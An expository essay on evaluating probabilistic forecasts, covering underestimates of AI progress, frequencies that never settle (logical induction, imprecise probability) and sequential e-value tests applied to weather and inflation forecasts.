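One possible cause is a habit of expecting slow change, which works well elsewhere. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) suggests that people who mostly forecast short-term events learn that "things will change more slowly than you think". The habit worked well on many questions in the 2022 tournament. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. But the habit can't be the whole explanation, because the same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

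Some forecasts of AI have been about right or too high. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, and judges the predictions "just right" overall. In December 2024 the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence predicted the state of AI a year later, guessing somewhat too high on test scores but much too low on revenue. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, *AI 2027*, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

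The direction of the error may also depend on what people measure. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take people. Todd says most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. However, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside AI companies. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could complete at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Someone who raised every AI forecast to correct for past underestimates would therefore make forecasts about workplace tasks worse.

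Meteorologists use a plot to distinguish consistent bias from overconfidence, as Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) explain in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*. A weather forecast often consists of many possible values, and the analyst notes where the actual value ranks among them. Over many forecasts, each rank should be equally common. If outcomes pile up at one end, the forecasts are biased, and if they pile up at both ends, the range is too narrow. Three outcomes of Todd's formal forecasts were within his range and two were well above it, which hints at bias, but five outcomes are far too few for such a plot.

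### The defence of these forecasts

Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. One defence depends on the exact wording of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem. The question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance by 2027 and a 40% chance by 2030. The median forecast for 2030 was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters.

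OpenAI's proof appeared in September 2026, so the two-year wait cannot end before September 2028, and Mayland's 2% will almost certainly prove an excellent forecast. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported on 3 December that AI-assisted work had solved several of the problems, but nobody had received a prize for them. Todd calls his own forecast, a 7% chance by December 2027, "woefully off", but if he was answering the same question as Mayland, it was probably a good forecast too. This defence doesn't apply to the 2.3% for the Olympiad, which had no two-year wait, or to the 5% if that question was only about finding a proof.

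Another defence is that the forecasters lacked important information. Mayland gave weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Problem. Other forecasters may never have seen it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it began its attempt after hearing rumours on 1 September and used a much-improved internal model. Outsiders could hardly have known about this in the summer. This defends the forecasters' judgement fairly, but it gives no reason to rely on their next forecast, because outsiders will keep making the same mistake if AI companies are usually ahead of what the public can see.

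### How many independent errors?

If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If faster-than-expected progress would have produced all four together, their joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3% (about 1 in 43). With a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, the four results would count as only about 1.2 independent ones, from 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8).

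Todd's list has the same weakness. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and he says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. That one mistake would make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue too low at the same time.

Errors from different years are better evidence, because later forecasters could learn from earlier surprises. There are perhaps four such rounds: the 2022 tournament, the surveys of late 2025, the Millennium forecast of mid-2026, and a survey from December 2024 that Todd cites. In that last survey, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. If each round were equally likely to err in either direction, all four would err in the same direction one time in eight. That is weak evidence of bias, especially since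 people remember these rounds partly because the forecasts failed.

The size of the errors adds to the evidence. If two events were independent and had chances of 2.3% and 5%, both would happen about once in 870 tries. But nobody chose these two forecasts at random. To interpret them, we need to know how many other advances in AI the same forecasters considered just as unlikely, and how many of those failed to happen. If they had given 5% to 40 advances, we would expect about two to happen even if the forecasts were well calibrated.

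The dozen or so errors on the lists are better counted as three or four partly independent ones. That is enough to distrust very low probabilities for AI milestones in mathematics and programming, but too few to calculate a reliable correction. Comparing AI forecasters with people won't reveal the problem, because both gave the 5% forecast and a paired comparison cancels the errors they share. An AI system could match the superforecasters on every question about AI progress while both were badly wrong, so evaluators should group these questions separately and compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

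## Judging forecasts when the frequency has no limit

A forecaster can give the right probability every time and still have a record whose frequencies swing up and down forever. This can happen when forecasts come in groups that share an outcome, like the related questions in the invented log, and each group is much larger than the last. Waiting for the hit rate to settle then doesn't help, so the evaluator has to count the forecasts differently or report a range.

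### What a finite log leaves open

No finite log can show whether a hit rate will settle. The invented log has a hit rate of 77% after 400 forecasts. If the next 216 forecasts all fail, the rate falls to 50%. Then 2,464 successes in a row would raise it to 90%, 2,464 failures would bring it back to 50%, and 22,176 successes would return it to 90%. If the runs keep growing like this, the rate never settles. But the same 400 entries could also be the start of a log whose rate settles at 77%, or at 10%.

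The spells of successes and failures have to keep getting longer to stop the hit rate from settling, because each new outcome changes the hit rate less as the log grows. If spells of 100 successes alternated with spells of 100 failures, the hit rate would settle at 50%.

In the extended log, 50% and 90% are limit points, values that the running hit rate comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. Every value in between is also a limit point, because the rate keeps moving between 50% and 90% in ever smaller steps. A running frequency always has at least one limit point, and it settles if it has only one.

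Dawid noted that the existence of a limit has to be assumed, and the law of large numbers doesn't remove that need. Under the law, a frequency settles with probability one if the outcomes are independent and all have the same probability, but the law can't show that the outcomes in a particular log meet these conditions. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) accepts that no valid deduction leads from a finite number of trials to a limit, so further assumptions are needed. Physics may supply them for dice, but there is no comparable theory of elections. In *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability* (2023), Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson call the belief in convergence "a matter of faith". They quote Andrei Kolmogorov, the founder of modern probability theory, who saw "no ground to believe that a random phenomenon should possess any definite probability".

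### The clusters example

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a sequence of mathematical statements, called "clusters", for which the right forecast never matches the share of true statements for long. The statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the statements in a block assert that the same distant digit of π is even, so they are either all true or all false. By the fourth block, the digit's position is a number too long to write out. If there is no shortcut for predicting these digits, a forecaster can do no better than assign 50% to every statement.

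Suppose the digits happen to make the blocks alternate between true and false, though the forecaster has no reason to expect this. The table compares a forecaster who always says 50% with one who always says 30%.

| Blocks so far | Statements | Share true | Brier score of 50% | Brier score of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100.0% | 0.250 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 11 | 9.1% | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 111 | 91.0% | 0.250 | 0.454 |
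| 4 | 1,111 | 9.1% | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 11,111 | 90.9% | 0.250 | 0.454 |
| 6 | 111,111 | 9.1% | 0.250 | 0.126 |

The latest block always contains about nine-tenths of all the statements so far. After a true block, the true blocks together are about 1 + 1/100 + 1/10,000 + … = 100/99 times as large as the latest one, and all the blocks together are about 1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 10/9 times as large. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a true share of 10/11. After a false block, the true share is 1/11.

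If the digits behave like coin tosses instead of alternating, the share swings more widely. Three true blocks in a row raise it above 99.9%, and runs of every length, both true and false, eventually occur. Every value from 0% to 100% is then a limit point of the share.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study the same pattern with coins, revealing each coin only after the forecasters have finished its block. They suggest the pattern could arise in physics simulations if larger simulated environments contain more copies of the same chaotic component. An AI forecaster could face something similar if its use grew tenfold every year and most of each year's questions depended on a single election.

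### Why the ranking keeps flipping

A forecast of 50% always has a Brier score of 0.25, because it is equally far from both outcomes. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 on a true statement and 0.09 on a false one. If a share *f* of the statements so far are true, its average is

0.49*f* + 0.09(1 − *f*) = 0.09 + 0.4*f*

This is below 0.25 whenever *f* is below 0.4. The share crosses 0.4 in every block, so the worse forecaster keeps taking and losing the lead, without end.

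Pairing the forecasts by question doesn't help, because these forecasters already answered the same questions. Treating the statements as independent would mislead an evaluator. After 1,111 statements, the 30% forecaster would appear to lead by about 36 standard errors, but after 11,111, the 50% forecaster would appear to lead by about 187.

Scores swing even more when forecasts are bolder. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor imagine a gambler who always forecasts 100%. The gambler's expected Brier score is 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But after any true block, at most a tenth of the gambler's forecasts have been wrong, so the score is at most 0.1. The gambler is therefore ahead about half the time, however badly the earlier blocks went.

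If a second gambler always forecasts 0%, no forecaster can keep up with both gamblers. It would have to average above 50% on every true block, or score much worse than the first gambler there, and below 50% on every false block, or score much worse than the second. This is impossible if the coins are fair. An evaluator therefore can't identify a good forecaster by checking whether its average score approaches that of its best rival.

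One possible remedy is to give later forecasts less weight. If the *n*th forecast has weight 1/*n*, each tenfold block has about the same total weight, and the gamblers lose their advantage. But this works only because the weights suit the size of the blocks. If the *k*th block has 10^(10^*k*) statements instead, the latest block again has about nine-tenths of the total weight. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor object that tailoring the weights to each case amounts to building in the right answer.

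### Counting one forecast per block

The swings disappear if we count only one forecast from each block. In the alternating example, the share of counted statements that are true then settles at 50%. The 50% forecaster still scores 0.25, while the 30% forecaster's score settles at 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.29.

But the evidence builds up slowly. If the blocks are like fair coin tosses, the score difference between the two forecasters averages 0.04 per block with a standard deviation of 0.2, so it takes about 100 blocks for the average to reach two standard errors. The hundredth block contains 10⁹⁹ statements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

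Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor give a way to count like this without knowing which outcomes share a cause. Their rule uses the time when each outcome becomes known. To compare two forecasters, they count a question on which the forecasts clearly differ, then count no other until the outcome of that one is known. If a gambler makes a thousand bets on one coin, only one of them counts.

Their algorithm, EvOp, compares every pair of forecasters in this way and follows the one whose worst result against any rival is best. They prove that if one of the forecasters always gives the right probability on some series of questions, EvOp's forecasts on that series eventually approach it. This guarantee does not apply if every available forecaster is slightly wrong, as real ones are. There is a bound on how long this convergence takes, but they write that calling it weak "is an understatement".

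An evaluator can apply the counting rule to a real log using only its dates, but the rule can discard most of the forecasts. If every question takes three months to resolve, the rule counts only about four forecasts a year. If the system in the invented log made all 400 of its forecasts within a year, only about four would count. When the evaluator knows which questions belong together, counting each group once keeps far more of the evidence.

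### Forecasters that no efficient trader can exploit

Another approach is to ask whether anyone could make money betting against the forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues use this idea to define a logical inductor, a forecaster that no efficient betting strategy can exploit. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily while a separate process slowly proves theorems.

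Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader is a program that sees the prices each day and decides what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. A trader exploits the forecaster if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. These possible gains and losses come from valuing its holdings in every way consistent with the theorems proved so far. Suppose a forecaster always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share a day and, once the proof appears, gain 50 cents on every new share, so its total gain has no limit.

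Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be a logical inductor, although the one they construct is far too slow to use. They also prove three theorems about the calibration of logical inductors. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability a logical inductor gives to the *i*th statement on day *i*, and let *t*ᵢ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Each statement has a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, which controls how much the statement counts. The statements must be easy to generate, each must have a proof or a disproof, and the weights must add up to infinity.

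**Recurring calibration (Theorem 4.3.3).** Choose a range of probabilities from *a* to *b*, such as 75% to 85%. Forecasts well inside the range have a weight of 1, and the weight falls smoothly to 0 at the edges. The weighted share of true statements is

*F*ₙ = Σ*w*ᵢ*t*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ

where the sums cover the first *n* statements. If *F*ₙ settles, it settles between *a* and *b*. If it doesn't, it has at least one limit point between *a* and *b*. The weights change smoothly because traders may not react abruptly to tiny price changes, a restriction that also prevents paradoxes in the inductor's beliefs about itself.

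**Recurring unbiasedness (Theorem 4.3.6).** The weights can now follow any rule that an efficient program can apply smoothly to the prices so far. The weighted average error is

*B*ₙ = Σ*w*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ) / Σ*w*ᵢ

Zero is always a limit point of *B*ₙ, so if *B*ₙ converges, it converges to zero. If every weight is 1, *B*ₙ is the average forecast minus the share of true statements.

This is stronger than calibration, which is easy to fake. If a forecaster's 80% forecasts come true too rarely, it can raise their hit rate to 80% by also giving 80% to statements it knows are true. But if an efficient program can pick out those statements, a weighting that counts only them will show an error of 20 points.

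**Unbiasedness from feedback (Theorem 4.3.8).** If the weights count only statements spaced far enough apart that an efficient program can work out each answer before the next counted forecast, *B*ₙ converges to zero.

### Why a limit point guarantees so little

In the alternating clusters example, a constant forecast of 50% has an average error of 0.5 − *f*. This error swings between about −41 and +41 percentage points and passes through zero in every block, so zero is one of its limit points. But it is within five points of zero for only about 4% of the statements, so an evaluator who checked the log on a random day would probably find the forecast badly miscalibrated, even though it is the right one.

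The average error of a constant 30% forecast also passes through zero in every block, as does that of every other constant forecast between 1/11 and 10/11. With equal weights, recurring unbiasedness therefore doesn't distinguish the right forecast from most of the wrong ones. The theorem is more useful than this suggests because it applies to every efficient weighting, including one that counts only the first statement in each block. With those weights, the average error of a constant 30% forecast settles at 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so a logical inductor can't keep forecasting 30%.

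Timely feedback strengthens the guarantee because a trader can settle one bet before making the next. Suppose shares are worth, on average, five cents more than their price. If a trader learns each answer before buying again, it can keep its stakes small, reinvest its gains and profit without limit. If the answers come much later, it may have to make thousands of bets that could all lose together. To limit its possible losses, it must then bet so little that the bias can persist.

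In the clusters example, counting one statement per block would meet the feedback condition if each answer were available before the next block. But the digits take far longer to compute, so the counted statements would have to be much further apart. For this case, Garrabrant and colleagues use another theorem (4.4.5), with weightings sparse enough to allow for the delay. If the share of true statements settles at 50% under every such weighting, the inductor's forecasts approach 50%, even though the overall share never settles.

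These theorems don't show how soon the forecasts become good. Changing the first million forecasts would not affect a limit, so a logical inductor could be very wrong for longer than anyone could observe it. The theorems show that good calibration is possible in principle, but a log of 400 forecasts can't confirm or refute them.

The guarantee is much stronger if the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies an idealised predictor that combines many hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The predictor relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Kusum proves that on every sequence, as long as the total weight keeps growing, all limit points of the weighted frequency of events with forecasts between *a* and *b* lie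 between *a* and *b*, whereas a logical inductor guarantees only that at least one does.

The proof compares the predictor with a rival that slightly adjusts its forecasts. To test whether the forecasts are too low, the rival multiplies the probability of each outcome *t* by 1 + *yw*(*t* − *p*), where *y* is a small positive number. If the predictor's forecasts really are too low, the rival will have a better log score. But the predictor's total log score can never fall more than a fixed amount *A* behind this rival's. From this, Kusum derives

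average shortfall ≤ *A*/(*yW*) + *y*

where *W* is the total weight so far. As *W* grows, the first term disappears, so the shortfall ends up no larger than *y*. Since *y* can be as small as we like, the shortfall must approach zero. Repeating the argument with −*y* shows that the forecasts can't stay too high either. If *A* were 50 and *y* were 0.05, a total weight of 20,000 would limit the shortfall to ten percentage points. Nobody can build this predictor, and *A* depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the rival.

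Immediate feedback also makes the clusters example easy. A forecaster who knows the pattern is uncertain only about the first statement in each block. After seeing whether it is true, they can forecast the rest with near certainty.

### Upper and lower frequencies

Instead of looking for a way to make the frequency settle, Fröhlich and colleagues use its limit points to define a range of probabilities. Let *r*ₙ(*A*) be the share of the first *n* cases in which event *A* happened. They define

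upper probability of *A* = lim sup *r*ₙ(*A*)

lower probability of *A* = lim inf *r*ₙ(*A*)

The lim sup is the highest limit point and the lim inf is the lowest. If they are equal, the frequency settles and the event has an ordinary probability. In the alternating clusters example, the lower probability that a statement is true is 1/11 and the upper is 10/11, and the same bounds apply to its being false. Ordinary probabilities of opposite events add up to exactly 1, but these two upper probabilities add up to more than 1 because true and false statements reach their high frequencies at different times.

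The definition also works for averages, including average scores. The 50% forecaster has a Brier score of exactly 0.25, while the 30% forecaster's ranges from 0.126 to 0.454. Neither forecaster is always ahead, so the ranges don't rank them, but they show that the 30% forecaster's lead is temporary.

Fröhlich and colleagues also prove a converse for cases with finitely many possible outcomes. They can construct a sequence to match any set of upper and lower averages that meets a few consistency conditions. For example, they can construct one whose frequency keeps moving between 60% and 70% forever.

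Their work builds on a 1982 paper by Peter Walley and Terrence Fine, who mostly started from a single trial with upper and lower probabilities and imagined repeating it. Fröhlich and colleagues start from the sequence itself. Walley and Fine also proposed a way to estimate a lower probability from data, which *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), a survey, gives as

min{*r*ⱼ(*A*) : *k*(*n*) ≤ *j* ≤ *n*}

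This is the lowest running frequency since case *k*(*n*). The starting point *k*(*n*) moves forward as the log grows, so the noisy early frequencies eventually drop out.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting point. In the alternating-blocks example, a true block ends at statement 11,111. If *k*(*n*) is half of *n*, the estimate at that point covers only the second half of the log, where the lowest running share is 82%. If *k*(*n*) is the square root of *n*, it covers everything from about statement 105 onward, including the low of 9.1%. But for any rule that moves the starting point forward, some sequences have spells so long that the estimate is repeatedly badly wrong. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, prove a negative result about this estimator too, though they argue that it is less troubling than it looks.

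An upper and lower frequency can also mislead someone who wants to know about the next few forecasts, because running rates change slowly. In the invented log, the running rate was between 77% and 84% at the end of each of the last three batches, but the hit rate within the latest batch was 66%.

### Real instability or badly grouped cases

A frequency may keep moving because the log mixes cases that belong in separate groups. Suppose the easy and hard questions from the earlier example, with hit rates of 95% and 60%, arrive in alternating blocks, each ten times as long as the one before. The overall hit rate will swing between about 63% and 92% forever. But if the evaluator scores the easy and hard questions separately, both hit rates settle.

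A settled overall rate doesn't rule out this kind of mixing. If the same easy and hard questions alternated, the overall rate would settle at 77.5%, and the large difference between them wouldn't show in it. Fröhlich and Williamson distinguish an overall frequency that doesn't settle from hidden groups with different frequencies, because either can occur without the other.

Fröhlich and colleagues think instability can be a real feature of the world. A frequency that never settles is an idealisation of one that keeps moving, just as a frequency that settles is an idealisation of one that looks steady. They cite experiments collected by Gorban in which frequencies kept fluctuating over very long periods. The longer version of their paper, *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (2023), opens with a 1993 remark by Victor Ivanenko and Valery Labkovsky that ordinary randomness breaks down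 when we study the "deliberate activity of people". This would apply to many questions people ask AI forecasters. But no finite set of experiments can show that a frequency would never have settled, and a hidden change in the mix of cases could produce the same fluctuations.

The two views also differ on whether more data would narrow the range. If each event has the same unknown probability and the outcomes are independent, the range reflects ignorance of that probability and will shrink as the log grows. If the frequency really never settles, the range from its lowest to its highest limit point remains even with unlimited data.

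de Cooman and De Bock (2021), in *Randomness Is Inherently Imprecise*, ask whether a range is always an artefact of describing a changing process with one constant forecast. They use a betting test in which the forecaster will buy a $1 ticket on an event at the lower probability and sell one at the upper. A sequence counts as random for that range if no allowed betting strategy can become infinitely rich without borrowing. Some sequences need a range only because the forecast has to stay constant, and a precise forecast that changes over time would suit them. But de Cooman and De Bock prove that others are random for a constant range and not for any more precise forecasts that a computer could produce. For those sequences, no computable regrouping of the cases could replace the range with exact probabilities.

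These are infinite mathematical sequences, so the result doesn't show that any real log is like this. Fröhlich and colleagues acknowledge the objection that we can't learn anything about a sequence's limit from a finite part of it, and ask what practical content their theory has. They answer that it needs added assumptions about selection rules, which pick out part of a sequence, such as every second case. For example, one could assume that the frequency stays unstable under every permitted rule, or that it settles under each rule but at different values.

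The second assumption suggests a practical method, which Fröhlich and colleagues credit to Cozman and Chrisman. The evaluator calculates the frequency in several subsets and uses the lowest as a lower bound. If the evaluator had chosen the four batches of the invented log as subsets in advance, the bound would be 66%. But the lowest frequency is partly due to chance. Even if every forecast independently had a 77% chance of coming true, the worst of four batches of 100 would average about 73%. An evaluator who tries dozens of subsets will find an even lower frequency, and should compare it with the lowest that chance alone would produce in the same number of subsets.

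## Testing a record continuously, without waiting for accuracy to converge

Repeatedly testing a growing record causes the same problem as searching through dozens of subsets, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. But evaluators have good reason to keep testing, because if a system starts to fail in March, they want to find out before a test planned for December.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

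An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the evaluator chooses the number of forecasts in advance and tests once. Suppose a system's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time, independently of each other. An evaluator who tests the record after each of four equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 13% chance of a false alarm. With ten checks, the chance is about 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm is certain, because even a perfect forecaster's number of hits will eventually differ from the expected number by two standard errors.

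Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 questions answered by two equally good forecasters. When they allowed early stopping after 150, 300 or 450 questions, a standard test at the 5% level found a difference 12% of the time. With more stopping points, the rate reached 15%. They suspect that early stopping is common, and it can be unintentional, as when researchers try a method on a small part of their data and continue only if the results look promising.

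### Betting against the forecasts

An evaluator can instead bet against the forecasts with imaginary money, starting with a stake of 1 and betting on each outcome at the odds the forecast implies. The factor by which the stake has grown is called an e-value. If the forecasts are right, the odds are fair and the e-value averages at most 1, whatever the betting strategy. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the forecasts, since the evaluator would have to be very lucky to get one if they were right.

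Suppose the forecast is *p* and the bettor thinks the probability is really *r*. The bet multiplies the stake by *r*/*p* if the event happens and by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. If *p* is right, the average factor is

*p* × *r*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*) = *r* + (1 − *r*) = 1

The bettor can choose a new *r* for every forecast, using all the outcomes so far, and the bet stays fair.

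Suppose the evaluator will stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, or after *n* forecasts if it never does. Stopping early can't make a fair game profitable, so the average final stake is still 1. Let *P* be the chance of reaching 20. The final stake is at least 20 in those cases and never below zero in the others, so its average is at least 20*P*. That average is 1, so *P* is at most 5%. Because *n* can be as large as we like, the chance of ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The evaluator can therefore check after every outcome, stop at any time, or carry on after an inconclusive result.

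The argument holds even if the true probabilities change with every forecast and the hit rate never settles, because each bet only has to be fair given the information available at the time. In the clusters example, the share of true statements swings forever, but someone who bets once per block against the 50% forecasts still has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times their starting money.

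A small e-value doesn't show that the forecasts are good. The bettor may have bet on the wrong fault, or the forecaster may have adapted its forecasts to the test.

### A bet that 80% really means 60%

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a system's 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time. A hit multiplies the stake by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and a miss multiplies it by 0.4/0.2 = 2. If the forecasts do come true 80% of the time, the average factor is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.

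If the evaluator is right, the stake tends to grow. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the average gain per forecast is

0.6 × ln 0.75 + 0.4 × ln 2 = 0.105

Reaching 20 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.00, which gives an estimate of about 29 forecasts on average. The actual average is slightly higher, because the last miss usually takes the stake past 20.

This bet gains in the long run only if the hit rate is below about 71%, so it would lose against a system whose 80% forecasts come true 77% of the time, even though that system is also overconfident. A bet on exactly 77% would gain against that system, but it would have grown only to 3.0 over the whole invented log. It would need about 1,100 forecasts to reach 20, compared with about 710 for an ordinary test planned in advance, so being able to check at any time reduces the test's power somewhat.

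The evaluator doesn't have to guess the size of the fault correctly. They can divide the stake among several guesses, or estimate *r* from past outcomes and update it as the log grows.

### How a long good record hides a recent failure

The four batches of the invented log had 86, 82, 74 and 66 hits. An ordinary test of all the forecasts so far, repeated after each batch, would never have raised an alarm. The total number of hits was 1.5 standard errors above expected after the first batch, 1.4 above after the second, 0.3 above after the third and 1.5 below after the fourth.

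A single bet on 60%, placed at the start, does no better. It has lost almost everything by the end of the second batch, and after 400 forecasts it is worth about one sixty-billionth of its original value. Even if the hit rate stayed at 66%, it would need about 610 more forecasts to reach 20. But the same bet started at forecast 301 multiplies its stake by 0.75⁶⁶ × 2³⁴, or about 98, by forecast 400.

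The evaluator can't simply claim the 98, because they would have chosen the starting point after seeing where the failures were. They can, however, plan several starting points in advance and divide the stake equally among them. Each part stays at its original value until its bet begins. The table shows the growth of each part:

| Bet starts at forecast | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 | After 400 |
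|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.000015 | almost 0 | 0.00006 |
| 201 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 3.7 |
| 301 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 97.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 25.3 |

An average of fair bets is also fair, so Ville's inequality applies to the bottom row. The final value of 25 is above 20, so it is a valid alarm, provided each outcome was available before the next bet. It does not explain the decline, since either a worse model or harder questions would have produced the same number.

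The early successes were evidence that the forecasts were sound at that time. The single bet fails because it also counts them as evidence about the latest forecasts. The longer the good record, the longer the bet takes to detect a decline. Suppose a system's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time for 1,000 forecasts, and then only 60% of the time. A bet on 60% that starts at the change would typically detect it in about 29 forecasts, when the overall hit rate had fallen only to 79.4%. The same bet started at the first forecast would need about 900 forecasts after the change.

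Planning more starting points shortens the wait but divides the stake further. With eleven starts, one every 100 forecasts, the newest bet in this example would have to grow by a factor of 220 to raise an alarm alone, which takes about 52 forecasts. With 400 starts, it would have to grow by a factor of 8,000. New bets are therefore best planned for times when a change is likely, such as the release of a new model version.

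### When outcomes arrive late

Multiplying the bets is fair only if each outcome is available before the next bet. Suppose two 80% forecasts depend on the same election, so that both come true or both fail. If the forecasts are right, multiplying the two bets gives an average of 0.8 × 0.75² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.25, so the bettor profits on average even though the forecasts have no fault. With 20 such forecasts, the average is about 210,000, because there is a 20% chance that all 20 fail together and the stake doubles 20 times.

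If the outcomes are independent, multiplying the bets is still fair at a time chosen in advance. Without that assumption, the evaluator can separate the forecasts into streams. For monthly forecasts of inflation three months ahead, the January, April, July and October forecasts form one stream, in which each outcome arrives in time for the next bet. The other months form two more streams. The evaluator multiplies the bets within each stream and averages the three results. Averaging is safe even if the streams are closely correlated, because correlation doesn't change the expected value of an average.

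Splitting the forecasts into streams and averaging the results greatly reduces the test's power. If the hits and misses in the last batch of the invented log were spread evenly over three streams, each stream would grow by a factor of the cube root of 97.5, so the average would be only 4.6. If the system had made all 100 forecasts before the first outcome arrived, there would be 100 streams with one bet each. The average would then be 0.66 × 0.75 + 0.34 × 2 = 1.2, which is almost no evidence, even though the number of misses is still 34.

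Choosing when to stop creates a further problem, because the other streams may already contain hints about the next outcome in the stream being evaluated. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, show that a fair bet can become unfair when extra information determines when it stops. They simulated random sequences of zeros and ones, and a bet that was fair to someone who saw only certain summary numbers. They then stopped each bet at the first run of five zeros, which those summaries did not reveal. The average stake at that point was 1.39, even though the sequences contained no pattern to detect.

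There are several repairs:

- The evaluator can decide to stop but wait for the outstanding outcomes before reading the result.
- Henzi and Ziegel's rule assumes the worst about the outstanding bets. For the bet on 60%, the worst outcome is a hit, so the threshold rises from 20 to 20/0.75, or about 27. The rule becomes very strict if a single bet can lose nearly everything.
- Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, take the highest value that each of *h* streams has reached so far, average these, and multiply the threshold by *e* ln *h*, where *e* is about 2.718. The threshold becomes about 60 with three streams and 135 with twelve.
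- Choe and Ramdas use an "adjuster", a function that shrinks the highest value so far enough to make it safe. One common adjuster, (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)/(ln *m*)², turns a peak of 98 into about 4.4.

### Weather forecasts at 22 German stations

Arnold and colleagues tested forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rainfall one, two and three days ahead at 22 German weather stations. They fitted their statistical corrections to data up to 2008 and tested the corrected forecasts on about 1,900 later days per station.

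As in the meteorologists' rank plot, the actual values should fall equally often into parts of the range that the forecast gave equal probability. The bettor staked money on any unevenness so far continuing. For instance, if temperatures had often been higher than expected, the bettor staked more on this happening again.

At Schwerin, the one-day wind forecasts looked well calibrated over the whole period, and the final e-value was close to zero, although it had been above 10 million at the end of 2011. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias reversed at about that time, so the errors cancelled in the overall record. The bettor then lost money by continuing to bet on the old error. The earlier peak is still evidence against calibration, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that calibrated forecasts would ever produce such a value. The researchers picked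 Schwerin as an illustration from 198 combinations of station, variable and lead time, but the chance that any of the 198 would reach 10 million by luck is still at most about 1 in 50,000.

How an e-value changes over time can also help locate a fault. On Helgoland, temperatures were often higher than forecast, and evidence of this built up in the first half of each year but not in the second. The correction method used separate settings for April to September and October to March, which did not match this pattern. At Mannheim, the e-value for two-day rainfall forecasts rose steadily to about 100,000 because the forecast ranges were too narrow throughout.

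### Inflation forecasts during economic shocks

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied the same method to inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They ran a backtest of models that ranged from "no change" to systems with about 20 economic series, refitting each model every month on the data up to that date. They compared the e-values with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, an ordinary test that they applied once to the whole period. These are some of the results for forecasts one month ahead:

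| Model and region | Ordinary test (p-value) | Peak e-value | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model, US | 0.97 | about 10,000 | 1990s |
| Dynamic factor model, euro area | 0.815 | about 10 million | rise from late 2022 |
| Random forest, US | almost 0 | about 10¹⁴ | not given |
| Random forest, euro area | 0.004 | about 100 | early, then below 1 |

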